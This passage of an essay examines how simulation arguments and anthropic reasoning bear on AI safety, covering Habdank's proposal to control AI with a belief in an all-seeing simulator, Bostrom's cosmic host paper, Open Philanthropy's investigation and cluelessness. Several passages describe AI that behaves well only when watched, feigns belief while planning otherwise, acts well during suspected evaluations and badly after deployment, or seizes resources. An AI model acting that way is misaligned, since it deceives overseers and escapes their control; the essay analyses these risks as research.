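Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, addressed to the AI itself, argues that the AI is probably in a simulation designed to test its benevolence, and that there may be many nested levels of simulation. An AI that passed one test and seemed to reach the outside world would then have to wonder whether it was in another. This could keep it cautious for longer than Matolcsi's plan, in which the AI would bind itself early because its doubts will fade as it expands through space.

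The AI could still read the argument and reject it. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AI systems on a whole worldview he calls Simulation Theology. In it, a being outside our world runs the simulation to train human minds for work in basement reality. This being can see everything, including an AI's private reasoning, and can step in or shut the simulation down. An AI that killed or enslaved people, or made their lives too uniform, would ruin the training and so risk its own destruction.

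Habdank takes the idea from psychological research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe in a God who sees everything and punishes wrongdoing. He thinks current training methods produce AI that behaves well only while somebody is watching, and that such an AI would behave well all the time if it believed it could never escape being watched. He grants that the effect of such a belief varies between groups of people and may not carry over to machines.

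His worldview has ten parts, and he considers all of them necessary. For example, the AI must not know exactly what the simulator is trying to achieve, or it could look for ways to cheat. It must also believe that the simulator has no use for AI minds outside the simulation, or it might try to take humanity's place.

This last belief seems the hardest to defend. Habdank bases his worldview on the way engineers train robots in simulated worlds before giving them real bodies. But an AI resembles those robots much more closely than people do, so it could reasonably conclude that the simulation exists to train AI and that people are just part of the training environment. The worldview could also be harmful if an AI believed it, because Habdank says the simulation teaches people resilience under adversity, and this might give the AI a reason not to relieve too much of it.

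Habdank claims only that believing this worldview might make an AI safer, not that the worldview is true. A capable AI that had read his paper would therefore know that somebody had designed its beliefs to control it. He accepts that an AI might reject the worldview as less simple than the alternatives, or pretend to believe it while planning something else.

He proposes four stages of testing. Researchers would first fine-tune existing models (train them further) on scenarios built around the worldview. They would then look inside the models for signs of the beliefs, add the worldview to the written principles that guide some models, and finally include it in a model's original training. At each stage they could compare how often the models deceived people or resisted shutdown. The paper reports no results from any stage, and Nelson and Matolcsi rely on argument alone.

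Current models sometimes suspect that researchers are evaluating them, but this is different from believing that the world is simulated. A model that suspects an evaluation usually thinks a particular task is fake and can expect real tasks later, so it might behave well during the suspected test and badly afterwards. Anthropic capture would work only if the model still doubted that its world was real once it was deployed and able to do harm.

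### Building an AI for a cosmic host

The people who build a superintelligent AI could also take account of whoever might be watching. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft written mostly as an outline, argues that we may have moral and selfish reasons to do so. The cosmic host is Bostrom's term for whatever being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might include simulators, advanced civilisations elsewhere in a huge universe, gods, or AIs that people later create. Bostrom can therefore say that a host probably exists without saying that we are probably simulated.

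His argument has several steps:

- The host may not directly control what happens here. Even simulators, who presumably could, may have reasons not to interfere.
- It may still care what happens here, either for our sake or because its members respond to how they expect us to behave.
- Its members may share norms, because advanced civilisations come to want similar things or because they have learned to cooperate.
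- If so, we have reason to respect those norms, and to build AI that will respect them too.

The selfish reason is that the host may be able to affect our interests. Bostrom explains the moral reason by comparing us to someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If all the other passengers want the window open, that person may have a duty to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to force it shut.

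Nobody knows what the norms are, so Bostrom guesses from what makes a good citizen among people. A superintelligent AI that was a good cosmic citizen would be modest and cooperative, respect the preferences of others, and help settle conflicts. It might keep some of its resources for its own purposes, but shouldn't decide alone how much. For instance, humans might favour one vote per civilisation, while the host might give more votes to older civilisations or those with more energy.

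This plausibly makes an AI's cooperative character more important than its exact goals. It also favours goals that an AI can satisfy with limited resources. Bostrom notes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be a good neighbour. He adds that an AI with modest goals could be easier to build than one that fully shares human values.

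Safety researchers would have reason to want such an AI even if there were no host, because it would gain less by seizing everything. Nelson's and Matolcsi's offers would also work better on it.

But the host's interests could conflict with ours. In one case Bostrom considers, failed attempts to align AI nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs. The host might then prefer that we fail too. If failures instead produce AIs with competing demands for resources, the host may prefer that we succeed. An AI that put the host first might switch itself off if it decided the host would prefer it not to exist. The paper gives no probabilities for these cases, so it doesn't establish whether the host would approve of AI safety work.

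### Would the host want us to hurry?

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because such an AI would be better than people at working out cosmic norms and acting on them. He suggests that the time lost to a delay would matter fairly little to the host. Delay might make the AI better or worse behaved by the host's standards, and he can't tell which. The clearest effect of delay is that in some cases it makes it more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence, because civilisation collapses first or the delay becomes permanent.

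The kind of pause therefore matters. In one of Bostrom's examples, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops for six months to check its safety measures. This pause is self-limiting because rivals will soon catch up. In his other example, governments ban advanced AI models worldwide for six months. Bostrom thinks this pause is more likely to become permanent because public hostility to AI and the agencies that enforce the ban may both grow.

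Even so, a host that wanted a good cosmic citizen might favour a long pause. Suppose a pause would raise the chance that a newly built superintelligence is a good citizen from 60% to 70%. If the host cares only about getting a good citizen, it should prefer the pause unless the chance of the pause becoming permanent is above about 14%. If it also fears a hostile superintelligence, it should accept a higher chance of a permanent pause.

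Bostrom's conclusion that the host might favour a short timeline thus depends on leaving out the AI's character, because it is unclear which way that would change the result. He himself says the host may prefer us to solve the alignment problem first if waiting doesn't make permanent failure much more likely. This gives a regulator some reason to prefer pauses with a clear end, but not to oppose pauses in general.

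### Do advanced minds share norms?

A 2026 critique argues that the cosmic host paper rests on five untested assumptions about advanced minds. These minds would have to be rational in something like our sense, able to coordinate over enormous distances, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences would also have to give us reasons to act, and our AI would have to be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five are true would be about a third.

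The critic gives several reasons why civilisations might not share norms. Octopuses are clever and dextrous but build no technology, so intelligence needn't lead to minds like ours. Some civilisations might hide, stay at home, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Others might be powerful enough to impose their wishes, which would be domination rather than a shared norm. Light takes so long to travel between civilisations that they would struggle to negotiate or check that others were keeping an agreement.

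The point about distance doesn't apply to simulators, who have direct access to the world they run, and the critic says it matters that this part of the argument leaves simulations out. The doubt about whether an AI could discover the norms applies to both simulators and aliens. Even a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly might lack the evidence to tell whether a host exists or what it wants. The critic therefore suggests giving cosmic norms only a small weight in an AI's decisions at first, and raising it if the evidence improves.

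The same critic has studied how language models respond to the idea. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes how models wrote sets of principles for a superintelligent AI, one assuming a 10% chance that a cosmic host exists and another assuming 90%. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates with different ethical views helped draft the principles, and one of them represented the host.

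Other models then read these principles and chose what to do in 30 moral dilemmas. They could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the host's supposed preferences. The main measure was steerability, the post's term for how far reading the principles shifted a model's answers.

In early results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer and chose the host's side more often after reading the 90% version. When the critic had pairs of models discuss the paper, some objected that the idea could do harm by hiding political choices about AI behind a very speculative being.

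Developers have since replaced the models tested, and the results measure how readily a model follows a document it is given. A model may pick the host's side in a story while thinking it very unlikely that the host exists. The critic also notes that the dilemmas drew on fiction the models had probably seen in training, and plans to use a text-based game to test whether the principles affect what models do.

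## Have the arguments changed what AI safety organisations do?

The proposals for influencing simulators or restraining a hostile AI come mostly from individuals writing papers and blog posts. An organisation could take all of them seriously without changing what it does. If the arguments have had an effect, it might show in the reports that organisations write for policymakers or in how funders divide their money.

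### Two reports from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. None of its chapter or section titles mentions the simulation argument, the doomsday argument or anthropic reasoning, and the word "Anthropic" appears only as the name of a company that reviewed the work.

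This tells us little about what the contributors believe. They set out to summarise scientific evidence about risks from the most capable AI, and they don't recommend policies, so a contributor who thought we were probably simulated would have had no obvious place to mention it.

A report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, is a better test because it deals with how to plan under deep uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its eight recommendations and research agenda don't use the simulation or doomsday argument. An appendix on the history of forecasting does include two paragraphs on a problem in anthropic reasoning, namely whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that AI is feasible.

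Even this mention is weak evidence of influence. Sarma and colleagues explain that language models did the primary drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. A model trained on the literature might include the topic even if no RAND analyst had relied on it.

AI companies could accept both arguments without changing their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, these frameworks call for stronger protections once a model shows a specific dangerous capability. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, doesn't depend on how many people will ever live or on whether simulators are watching.

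Two reports are far too few to show what every laboratory, funder and government institute does, and an argument may have had influence even if the reports don't mention it. Authors often leave out ideas that matter to them, as Bostrom did in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

At least one recent piece of alignment research, Habdank's proposed worldview for AI systems, uses the simulation hypothesis as a way to control AI, but it doesn't change which risks researchers should work on.

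### The investigation at Open Philanthropy

The best-documented attempt to use these arguments in a funding decision was at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra described it in a January 2021 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions of dollars, and it divided its giving among three broad worldviews, which focused on helping people now, helping animals now, and protecting the long-term future. Part of Cotra's job was to work out how much money each should get. The case for giving to protect the long-term future depended partly on how large that future could be.

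Cotra first looked into whether people could settle other stars. Ships carrying living humans would have to be enormous, and it wasn't clear who would pay for them. Small craft carrying uploaded human minds on computers seemed much more feasible. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that a 50% chance of success would only halve the expected value of the future, and Cotra agreed. Practical obstacles to space travel therefore wouldn't change the comparison, but the doomsday and simulation arguments might.

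Cotra leaned towards SIA, which blocks the doomsday argument. She admitted that this was partly because she wanted a normal conclusion, but SIA didn't fully give her one. Taken far enough, it seemed to imply that Wiblin should be extremely confident that the universe was densely packed with copies of him having the same conversation, because such a universe would contain the most people with his experiences.

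The simulation argument limited how much more valuable the future could be than the present, but Cotra also saw a more disruptive consequence. If we are simulated, our actions might matter mostly by changing how much computing power our simulation uses, and so how much the simulators have left for other things. This would apply to malaria nets as much as to AI safety, so a funder would have to compare grants by their effects on the simulators' world, which nobody here has seen.

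Cotra thought the argument might also change what we should want from AI. If most of what matters is outside our simulation, perhaps we should use AI to find out what the simulators want instead of building it to serve our own goals. An AI that didn't share our goals might or might not be less of a disaster in that case, and she wasn't sure that we should cooperate with simulators at all.

She gave up the project without reaching firm conclusions, because getting it ready to publish would have taken too much work. Before starting, she had been more committed than ever to the astronomical case for the long-term future. Afterwards she had, in her metaphor, found her stop on the "train to crazy town". She still expected to spend most of her energy on existential risk, but she was less willing to stake everything on the astronomical case and had more sympathy for people who found it too strange.

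This change came about because Cotra became less confident in following this kind of reasoning wherever it led, not because a calculation made the future look small. Her example of a limit was ten million to one, which would still leave the far future well ahead. The doomsday and simulation arguments were only part of the cause, since other puzzles also contributed, including how to do ethics in an infinite universe.

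### Did any money move?

In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra discussed three ways to divide a budget between worldviews. A funder could give everything to the worldview under which the most is at stake, or give each one a share in proportion to its plausibility. The funder could also follow a "fairness agreement", the bargain that supporters of each worldview would have made before they knew what the world was like. For instance, longtermists might have agreed to give up money if existential risk turned out to be tiny, in return for extra money if it turned out to be high.

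The table shows what would happen if the simulation argument cut the far future's lead over the present from 10⁴⁰ to ten million, the two figures in Cotra's example. It assumes that the funder finds longtermism 40% plausible.

| How the funder divides the money | Long-term share with a lead of 10⁴⁰ | Long-term share with a lead of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the highest stakes | 100% | 100% |
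| In proportion to plausibility | 40% | 40% |
| Fairness agreement | Depends on what the worldviews expected | Smaller |

Even making the future enormously smaller therefore makes no difference under the first two methods. Cotra suggested using fairness agreements for perhaps a quarter of the money, so a smaller future would affect at most about a quarter of the budget.

Fairness agreements also lead to a strange result if longtermists are imagined bargaining before they knew the size of the universe. They would have given up nearly all their money in smaller universes to have more in the largest one. Our universe could always have been larger, so they might be left with almost nothing here. Cotra saw this as a reason to take some money away from longtermism, but not all of it.

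The arguments could also affect a budget by making longtermism seem less plausible, which is closer to what happened to Cotra. Suppose ten people have an equal say over a billion dollars, and one of them lowers the share they want for long-term causes from 60% to 40%. The average share falls by two percentage points, or $20 million. Nobody could tell from the list of grants that a philosophical argument caused the change.

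In the interview, Cotra didn't attribute any change in Open Philanthropy's budget to the doomsday or simulation arguments. When Wiblin asked what had changed in its priorities since 2017, she described a move from three worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller categories. Staff would judge each category by its estimated cost-effectiveness and by qualities that are harder to measure, such as whether they could learn from results and how easily they might fool themselves.

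Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that it would probably recommend at least half of its available money for long-term causes. In 2022, Carlsmith still cited that figure as evidence that much of the movement's money was on track to go to such causes. A large cut after Cotra's investigation is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

Cotra's other big project of the period, a forecast of when AI would transform the world, had a much clearer connection to spending. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had justified its focus on AI partly by estimating at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years. Cotra's estimate was 12–15% by 2036, which supported the existing priority. She finished that report but hoped somebody else would take up the simulation argument. She said she would be interested in funding such a person, and that the simulation argument might be the most neglected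 question about global priorities relative to its importance.

### Private interest and public silence

Cotra's account fits Carlsmith's observation about how seriously philosophically minded effective altruists take these objections. Carlsmith bases this observation on his own experience in the movement since about 2013, not on a survey. He contrasts this private interest with two books, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

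The group known to have taken an interest was also small. Carlsmith thanks Carl Shulman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for long conversations about where such reasoning leads, and Cotra mentioned Christiano as someone who thought about the simulation argument in his spare time. Their interest doesn't show that most people working on AI safety have considered the arguments, though a few well-placed people can greatly influence a young field.

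Some money did go to studying the arguments. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, gave Carlsmith the scholarship that paid for his doctoral work. Funding research on an argument is different from acting on its conclusions, but it means the arguments had some effect.

### Does our own evolution show that AI is feasible?

Anthropic reasoning has been used more directly in forecasting AI. Some philosophers and technologists have argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a gap in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but in either case everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves will live on a planet where it did.

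Suppose there are a trillion planets with life, and we think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one in ten of them or on one in a million. SIA favours the first possibility by 100,000 to one, because it would produce 100,000 times as many civilisations. If the reference class contains only beings of human-level intelligence, SSA leaves the odds at one to one, since all such beings would see that intelligence had evolved on their planet.

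SIA thus supports the case for feasible AI with almost no evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable, so they also look for evidence that counts under SSA. Our existence guarantees that everything needed for human intelligence evolved at least once, but not that any of it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so octopuses developed their large nervous systems, good memories and tool use independently of us. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately.

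This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about earlier steps, because all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor. It also doesn't show whether the last step to human-level intelligence was hard, or whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could ever develop that far.

More evidence comes from timing. Suppose Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and we appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of that period. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a row, about 0.8ⁿ of the planets that complete them in time do so at least as early as we did.

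| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The figure for seven steps matches one that Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. Our appearance with a billion years to spare is therefore strong evidence against dozens of hard steps. The same kind of model suggests at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

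But we can't use the model to work out how hard each step was. Hanson compared the problem to picking several locks within an hour. If we hear only about people who succeeded, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will seem to take about the same time, because both had to open within the hour.

At least one AI safety organisation had put anthropic reasoning on its research agenda. A forum post announcing *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* presented the paper as recent work from the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called. In it, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". They find strong support for the argument under SIA and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under SSA.

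Later forecasters made little use of the result. Cotra's report on AI timelines estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the total computation done over the course of evolution as one reference point. Forecasts of this kind have mostly ignored selection effects.

The correction could be large. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers who copied evolution blindly should expect to need about a million attempts, and so a million times as much computing. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take another nine or ten years. But this would delay only blind copying, and engineers can use faster methods.

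Forecasts have since moved for other reasons. According to Sarma and colleagues, in 2022 Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, because algorithms had become more efficient and scaling had gone faster than expected. By March 2026, Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) described a forecast centred on the 2050s as no longer plausible, and said most current discussion was about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do, including how long a task they can complete, so forecasts depend much less on whether evolution was lucky.

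### Can we trust a past that we had to survive?

Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, have studied a different use of anthropic reasoning. Some researchers think the historical record is misleadingly reassuring because no one could find a catastrophe in their own past that had wiped out all life on Earth. They call this effect the anthropic shadow. For example, if humans could evolve only after ten million years without a major asteroid impact, everyone would find such a period in their past, however common impacts are. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas argues against the claim that this effect biases our estimates of risk.

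The dispute could affect how much priority AI gets. If natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have had only about a two in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. Our survival therefore seems to be evidence that the natural risk is much lower. If an anthropic shadow made that evidence worthless, we couldn't use it to rule out a natural risk that high, about 1% per century. That is ten times the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill assumed for an AI catastrophe. A funder might then want to spend more on protection against asteroids and volcanoes.

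If Thomas is right, this objection is no reason to abandon the usual practice of treating natural risks as small, and the funder can leave the budget unchanged. That would be a useful result, but outsiders could not tell from the budget whether the funder had considered the argument.

### The effect on Bostrom's own work

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the simulation argument has "clearly influenced" his intellectual work. The argument limits which beliefs about the future can be true together, and he finds this often matters when he thinks about humanity's long-term strategy. He reports a subtler effect on his personal life, including a deeper sense of humility about existence.

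The simulation argument may also have influenced others through Bostrom. Carlsmith says Bostrom's work has had a huge effect on his thinking, and many people first took the dangers of AI seriously after reading *Superintelligence*. This influence is very hard to trace, because readers can adopt Bostrom's concerns about AI without knowing which of them the simulation argument helped form.

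## Why have they changed so little, and is that justified?

People may set an argument aside for a bad reason. A funder might avoid the simulation argument out of embarrassment, for example, and still be right to leave it alone for some other reason. So we need to ask both whether each explanation stopped people from acting and whether it should have.

### Saving people alive today

People who work on AI safety may no longer need to appeal to the far future to justify their work. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected death toll is 800 million. Cutting the chance by 0.01 percentage points, from 10% to 9.99%, saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The calculation counts only people now alive, so the result is the same whether humanity would otherwise last a thousand years or a billion.

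The 10% is only an assumption, and the case depends heavily on it. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, and counts only people alive now. By their figures, the same money spent on malaria nets would save about 250,000 lives, at $4,000 each.

| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life | Value relative to bednets |
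|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 | 0.3 |
| 0.3% | 240,000 | $4,200 | 1 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 | 3 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 | 32 |

If their guess is about right, anyone who puts the danger above roughly 0.3% can prefer AI safety to bednets without counting anyone not yet born. The threshold is lower for governments of rich countries, which often pay far more than $12,500 to prevent one death at home. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would have people now alive accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk.

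Justifying AI safety work by the lives of people now alive protects it from arguments about the size of the future, such as the doomsday argument's effect on the stakes or Tomasik's ratio, but not from arguments about how likely a disaster is. In the example used to explain Grace's argument about the great filter, accepting SIA lowered the chance of a takeover by an expanding AI from 12.5% to 0.1%. If such a takeover would kill everyone, the cost of saving a life by preventing it rises from $100 to $12,500, and bednets save lives for less. A funder who cares only about people now alive therefore needs a reason to reject Grace's argument, or to think that the main danger comes from AI that wouldn't expand.

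Leaving the far future out of account can also change which AI policies look best. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often the better choice. For example, a person might have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,000 with a safe one. Launching superintelligence today would then give them more expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 96%.

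Waiting may be better still. A ten-year delay that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% gains about 100 expected years for each person who survives the delay, and nothing for those who die during it. In the astronomical case, which counts potential future lives, lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who counts only present lives still has a strong reason to make AI safe, but much less reason to wait for it. Bostrom left a planned second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, for future work, and he stresses that other important factors would affect the best date.

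Concern for people alive today can't fully explain why priorities changed so little, because the arguments had little visible effect even when funders such as Open Philanthropy openly relied on the far future to justify their priorities. This explanation is more convincing for people who joined the field later because they thought AI might kill them. A survey could test it by asking AI safety workers whether they would change jobs if they learned that humanity had only a thousand years left. Those who would stay don't need to assume that humanity has a long future, which is the premise the doomsday argument disputes.

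Those people are also justified in setting the doomsday argument aside. Doing so is harder to justify for someone who says that present lives are enough and then claims that AI safety is trillions of times better than bednets.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

People who do rely on the far future may ignore simulators because nobody knows what simulators want. Whether that is a good reason depends on a distinction Greaves draws in *Cluelessness* (2016).

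She begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people they meet. Sooner or later the delays change when some couple conceive, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the good deed. Such effects don't fade with time or reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 100 times the size of one effect. With a million effects, it will be about 1,000 times. So we have almost no idea whether helping the old lady will make the world better.

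We can still decide what to do, because the effects we can't foresee do cancel *in expectation*. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. We can therefore decide based on the effects we can foresee, which favour helping.

This reasoning gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, which can go wrong. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could put the chance that it is red at one in two, by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or at one in ten, by listing ten colours. Greaves thinks the reasoning plainly works for the old lady, even though nobody has found a rule for exactly when it works.

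Greaves calls other, harder cases complex. In these, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is malaria nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we don't have to treat them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

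Delaying AI is also a complex case if simulators might react to the delay. Suppose a grant to slow AI would save 500,000 lives in expectation, ignoring simulators, and that the simulators' reaction would either save another five million lives or cause five million deaths.

| Chance that simulators react well | Expected effect of their reaction | Expected effect of the grant overall |
|---|---|---|
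| 40% | 1 million lives lost | 500,000 lives lost |
| 50% | None | 500,000 lives saved |
| 60% | 1 million lives saved | 1.5 million lives saved |

If the reactions cancelled, the middle row would apply and the funder could ignore simulators. But if the evidence doesn't favour any one row, the sign of the total is indeterminate. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person would then keep the whole range of probabilities in mind. Under a lenient rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative beats it at every probability in the range, so the funder may either make the grant or refuse it. Under a strict rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it at any probability in the range, so neither choice is permissible.

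Even the lenient rule is a weak defence of existing priorities, because it allows AI safety organisations to adopt different priorities as well as to keep their current ones.

Greaves also takes seriously the reply that a rational person should settle on one probability. In that case, small differences of opinion matter a great deal. A funder who thinks simulators have a 46% chance of reacting well should make the grant, while one who thinks the chance is 44% should refuse. Funders then couldn't justify leaving simulators out on the grounds that we can't know what they want.

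DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues more generally that someone who cares impartially about all consequences can't say which strategy is better, because of what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. When we try to improve the whole future, we haven't thought of many of the outcomes that matter, unlike when we bet on a die and know all six. Someone planning for the long term in 1800, for example, would not have thought of AI. We picture other outcomes so vaguely that we can't say how good they would be.

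It would be a coincidence if the effects we haven't thought of were exactly as likely to be good as bad, and so cancelled in expectation. Discovering one of them usually changes what we should expect of the rest. For example, a researcher who finds that a safety technique has made developers careless should wonder if other techniques do the same, and someone else may have evidence pointing the other way.

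If DiGiovanni is right, the problem applies to much more than simulators. Research on controlling AI could prevent a takeover, but it could also encourage companies to build dangerous systems sooner, and nobody can trace either effect over a billion years. An organisation that sets simulators aside because their reactions are indeterminate should therefore ask whether the long-run effects of its own work are any clearer.

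AI safety researchers can answer that they are trying to keep people alive over the next few decades, when there are fewer unknowns and they can check some of their results. This is a good answer for someone who thinks people now alive have a special claim on us. The answer doesn't work for someone who counts all consequences equally, because a life saved today also changes who lives in the distant future.

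Cluelessness also fails to explain much of what people have done. Greaves observes that many people who feel clueless about charity give less, or give nothing. AI safety funders kept spending on their main work, so uncertainty about long-run effects seems to have kept them from acting only when the subject was simulators. It also doesn't explain why they didn't act on Tomasik's ratio or Grace's argument, since anyone who accepts the premises of either can tell which way to move money.

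### Getting off the train to crazy town

Perhaps people stop following these arguments when the next conclusion feels too strange. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra compared following philosophical arguments to riding "a train going to crazy town". Staff who focused on the near term got off before the stop where preventing existential risk is all that matters. Staff who focused on the long term stayed on, but there were later stops, including the doomsday and simulation arguments.

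This creates a consistency problem. A person who accepts the astronomical case has already agreed that a small chance of affecting a vast number of lives can outweigh a certain benefit to people they can see, and that a very odd conclusion can still be true. Carlsmith notes that some effective altruists take pride in accepting such conclusions. Yet the simulation argument also uses big numbers and probabilities to reach a strange conclusion. If its strangeness is enough reason to set it aside, other people can reject the astronomical waste argument for the same reason. The objection here is that longtermists aren't weird enough by their own standards, though critics usually complain that longtermism is too weird.

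Carlsmith rejects both of the options that may seem consistent, which are to follow philosophical arguments wherever they lead or to refuse to follow them at all. Nobody can refuse entirely, because common sense is already full of philosophical assumptions, and one group's common sense looks radical to another. There is also no known end point to follow the arguments to, since the theories start to fail. For example, infinity causes trouble for both utilitarianism and SIA, because infinite effects seem to outweigh everything else and there is no agreed way to rank them.

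Carlsmith adds that a person can treat each conclusion differently, so they don't have to choose a single point at which to stop following strange arguments. He would put serious effort into finding out where these arguments lead, but be slower to use them in high-stakes decisions. He is most cautious when an argument goes against common sense or seems to show what he calls "brittle cleverness".

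This is a reasonable rule as long as people apply it to the astronomical case too. Carlsmith thinks many longtermists already do, in effect. They work on AI, engineered pandemics and war between great powers, which all matter to people alive today, and they don't ask the present generation for extreme sacrifices. Someone who would let astronomical stakes override everything else would find the charge of inconsistency much harder to answer.

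Bostrom said in his 2014 talk that he had no crisp answer to the problem of undiscovered crucial considerations, but one of his suggestions was to assume that a new argument changes expected values by less than it seems to. Suppose an argument appears to show that a dollar spent on refuges is worth 10 units and a dollar spent on AI safety is worth 1. If there is a 40% chance that some later argument will swap the two figures, refuges are worth 6.4 units on average and AI safety 4.6. The lead shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 1.4, and a funder with experienced AI staff might lose more than that by switching. But refuges stay ahead unless a reversal is more likely than not, so the discount is a better reason to move less money, or to move it later, than to never move any.

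Bostrom also advised against hasty action, particularly steps that can't be undone. A funder who closes an AI safety programme may never get its people back, whereas paying a philosopher for another year commits the funder to very little. So it makes sense to keep existing programmes running while someone investigates the arguments. But Bostrom also recommended that investigation, and Cotra did not finish hers.

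Another defence is that a sensible funder divides its resources. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and then doing whatever the delegates would agree on. This prevents any single theory from controlling the whole budget, while still giving improbable theories a few delegates. If a funder with $1 billion gives a 2% chance to some view that simulations should guide its spending, the delegates for that view have $20 million to bargain with. Carlsmith's scholarship and Cotra's working time must have cost far less than that. Dividing resources therefore supports leaving most of the money where it is, but it does little to justify spending almost nothing on these questions.

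A funder can avoid this result by choosing which views get into the parliament. Cotra said Open Philanthropy doesn't admit the view that charity begins at home, because it wants to help people impartially. It would need a different reason to exclude the simulation argument, which is at least as impartial as longtermism.

Of the possible explanations, the one with the best evidence is that strangeness stopped people, because Cotra described it happening to her. But she is only one person, and she may have been unusually frank. Her account also suggests that people object more to an argument's conclusion than to the strangeness of its reasoning. She leaned towards SIA partly because it seemed to lead to a normal conclusion, although its reasoning is no less strange than SSA's. If others choose their anthropic rule in the same way, their choice is not evidence that the rule is right.

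### Reputation and careers

Working on simulators might also make a person look foolish or leave them without a job. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

In her interview, Cotra said most of the effort on the long-term side went into persuading people that causes with perhaps ten people working on them were reasonable to work on at all. A funder in that position has little to gain by adding that the world may be a simulation. She also worried that putting all the money into one kind of philanthropy could "make Open Phil look like a failure", because its results might not appear within anyone's lifetime. She was talking about long-term causes in general, so her comments show that reputation mattered to the organisation, but not that it affected how staff treated the simulation argument.

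Cotra also described a problem that could discourage any researcher. In an established academic field, researchers learn how much work makes a publishable paper, but nobody had settled how much was enough for the big questions Open Philanthropy studied. A project could keep growing for years and leave the researcher with nothing to show an employer.

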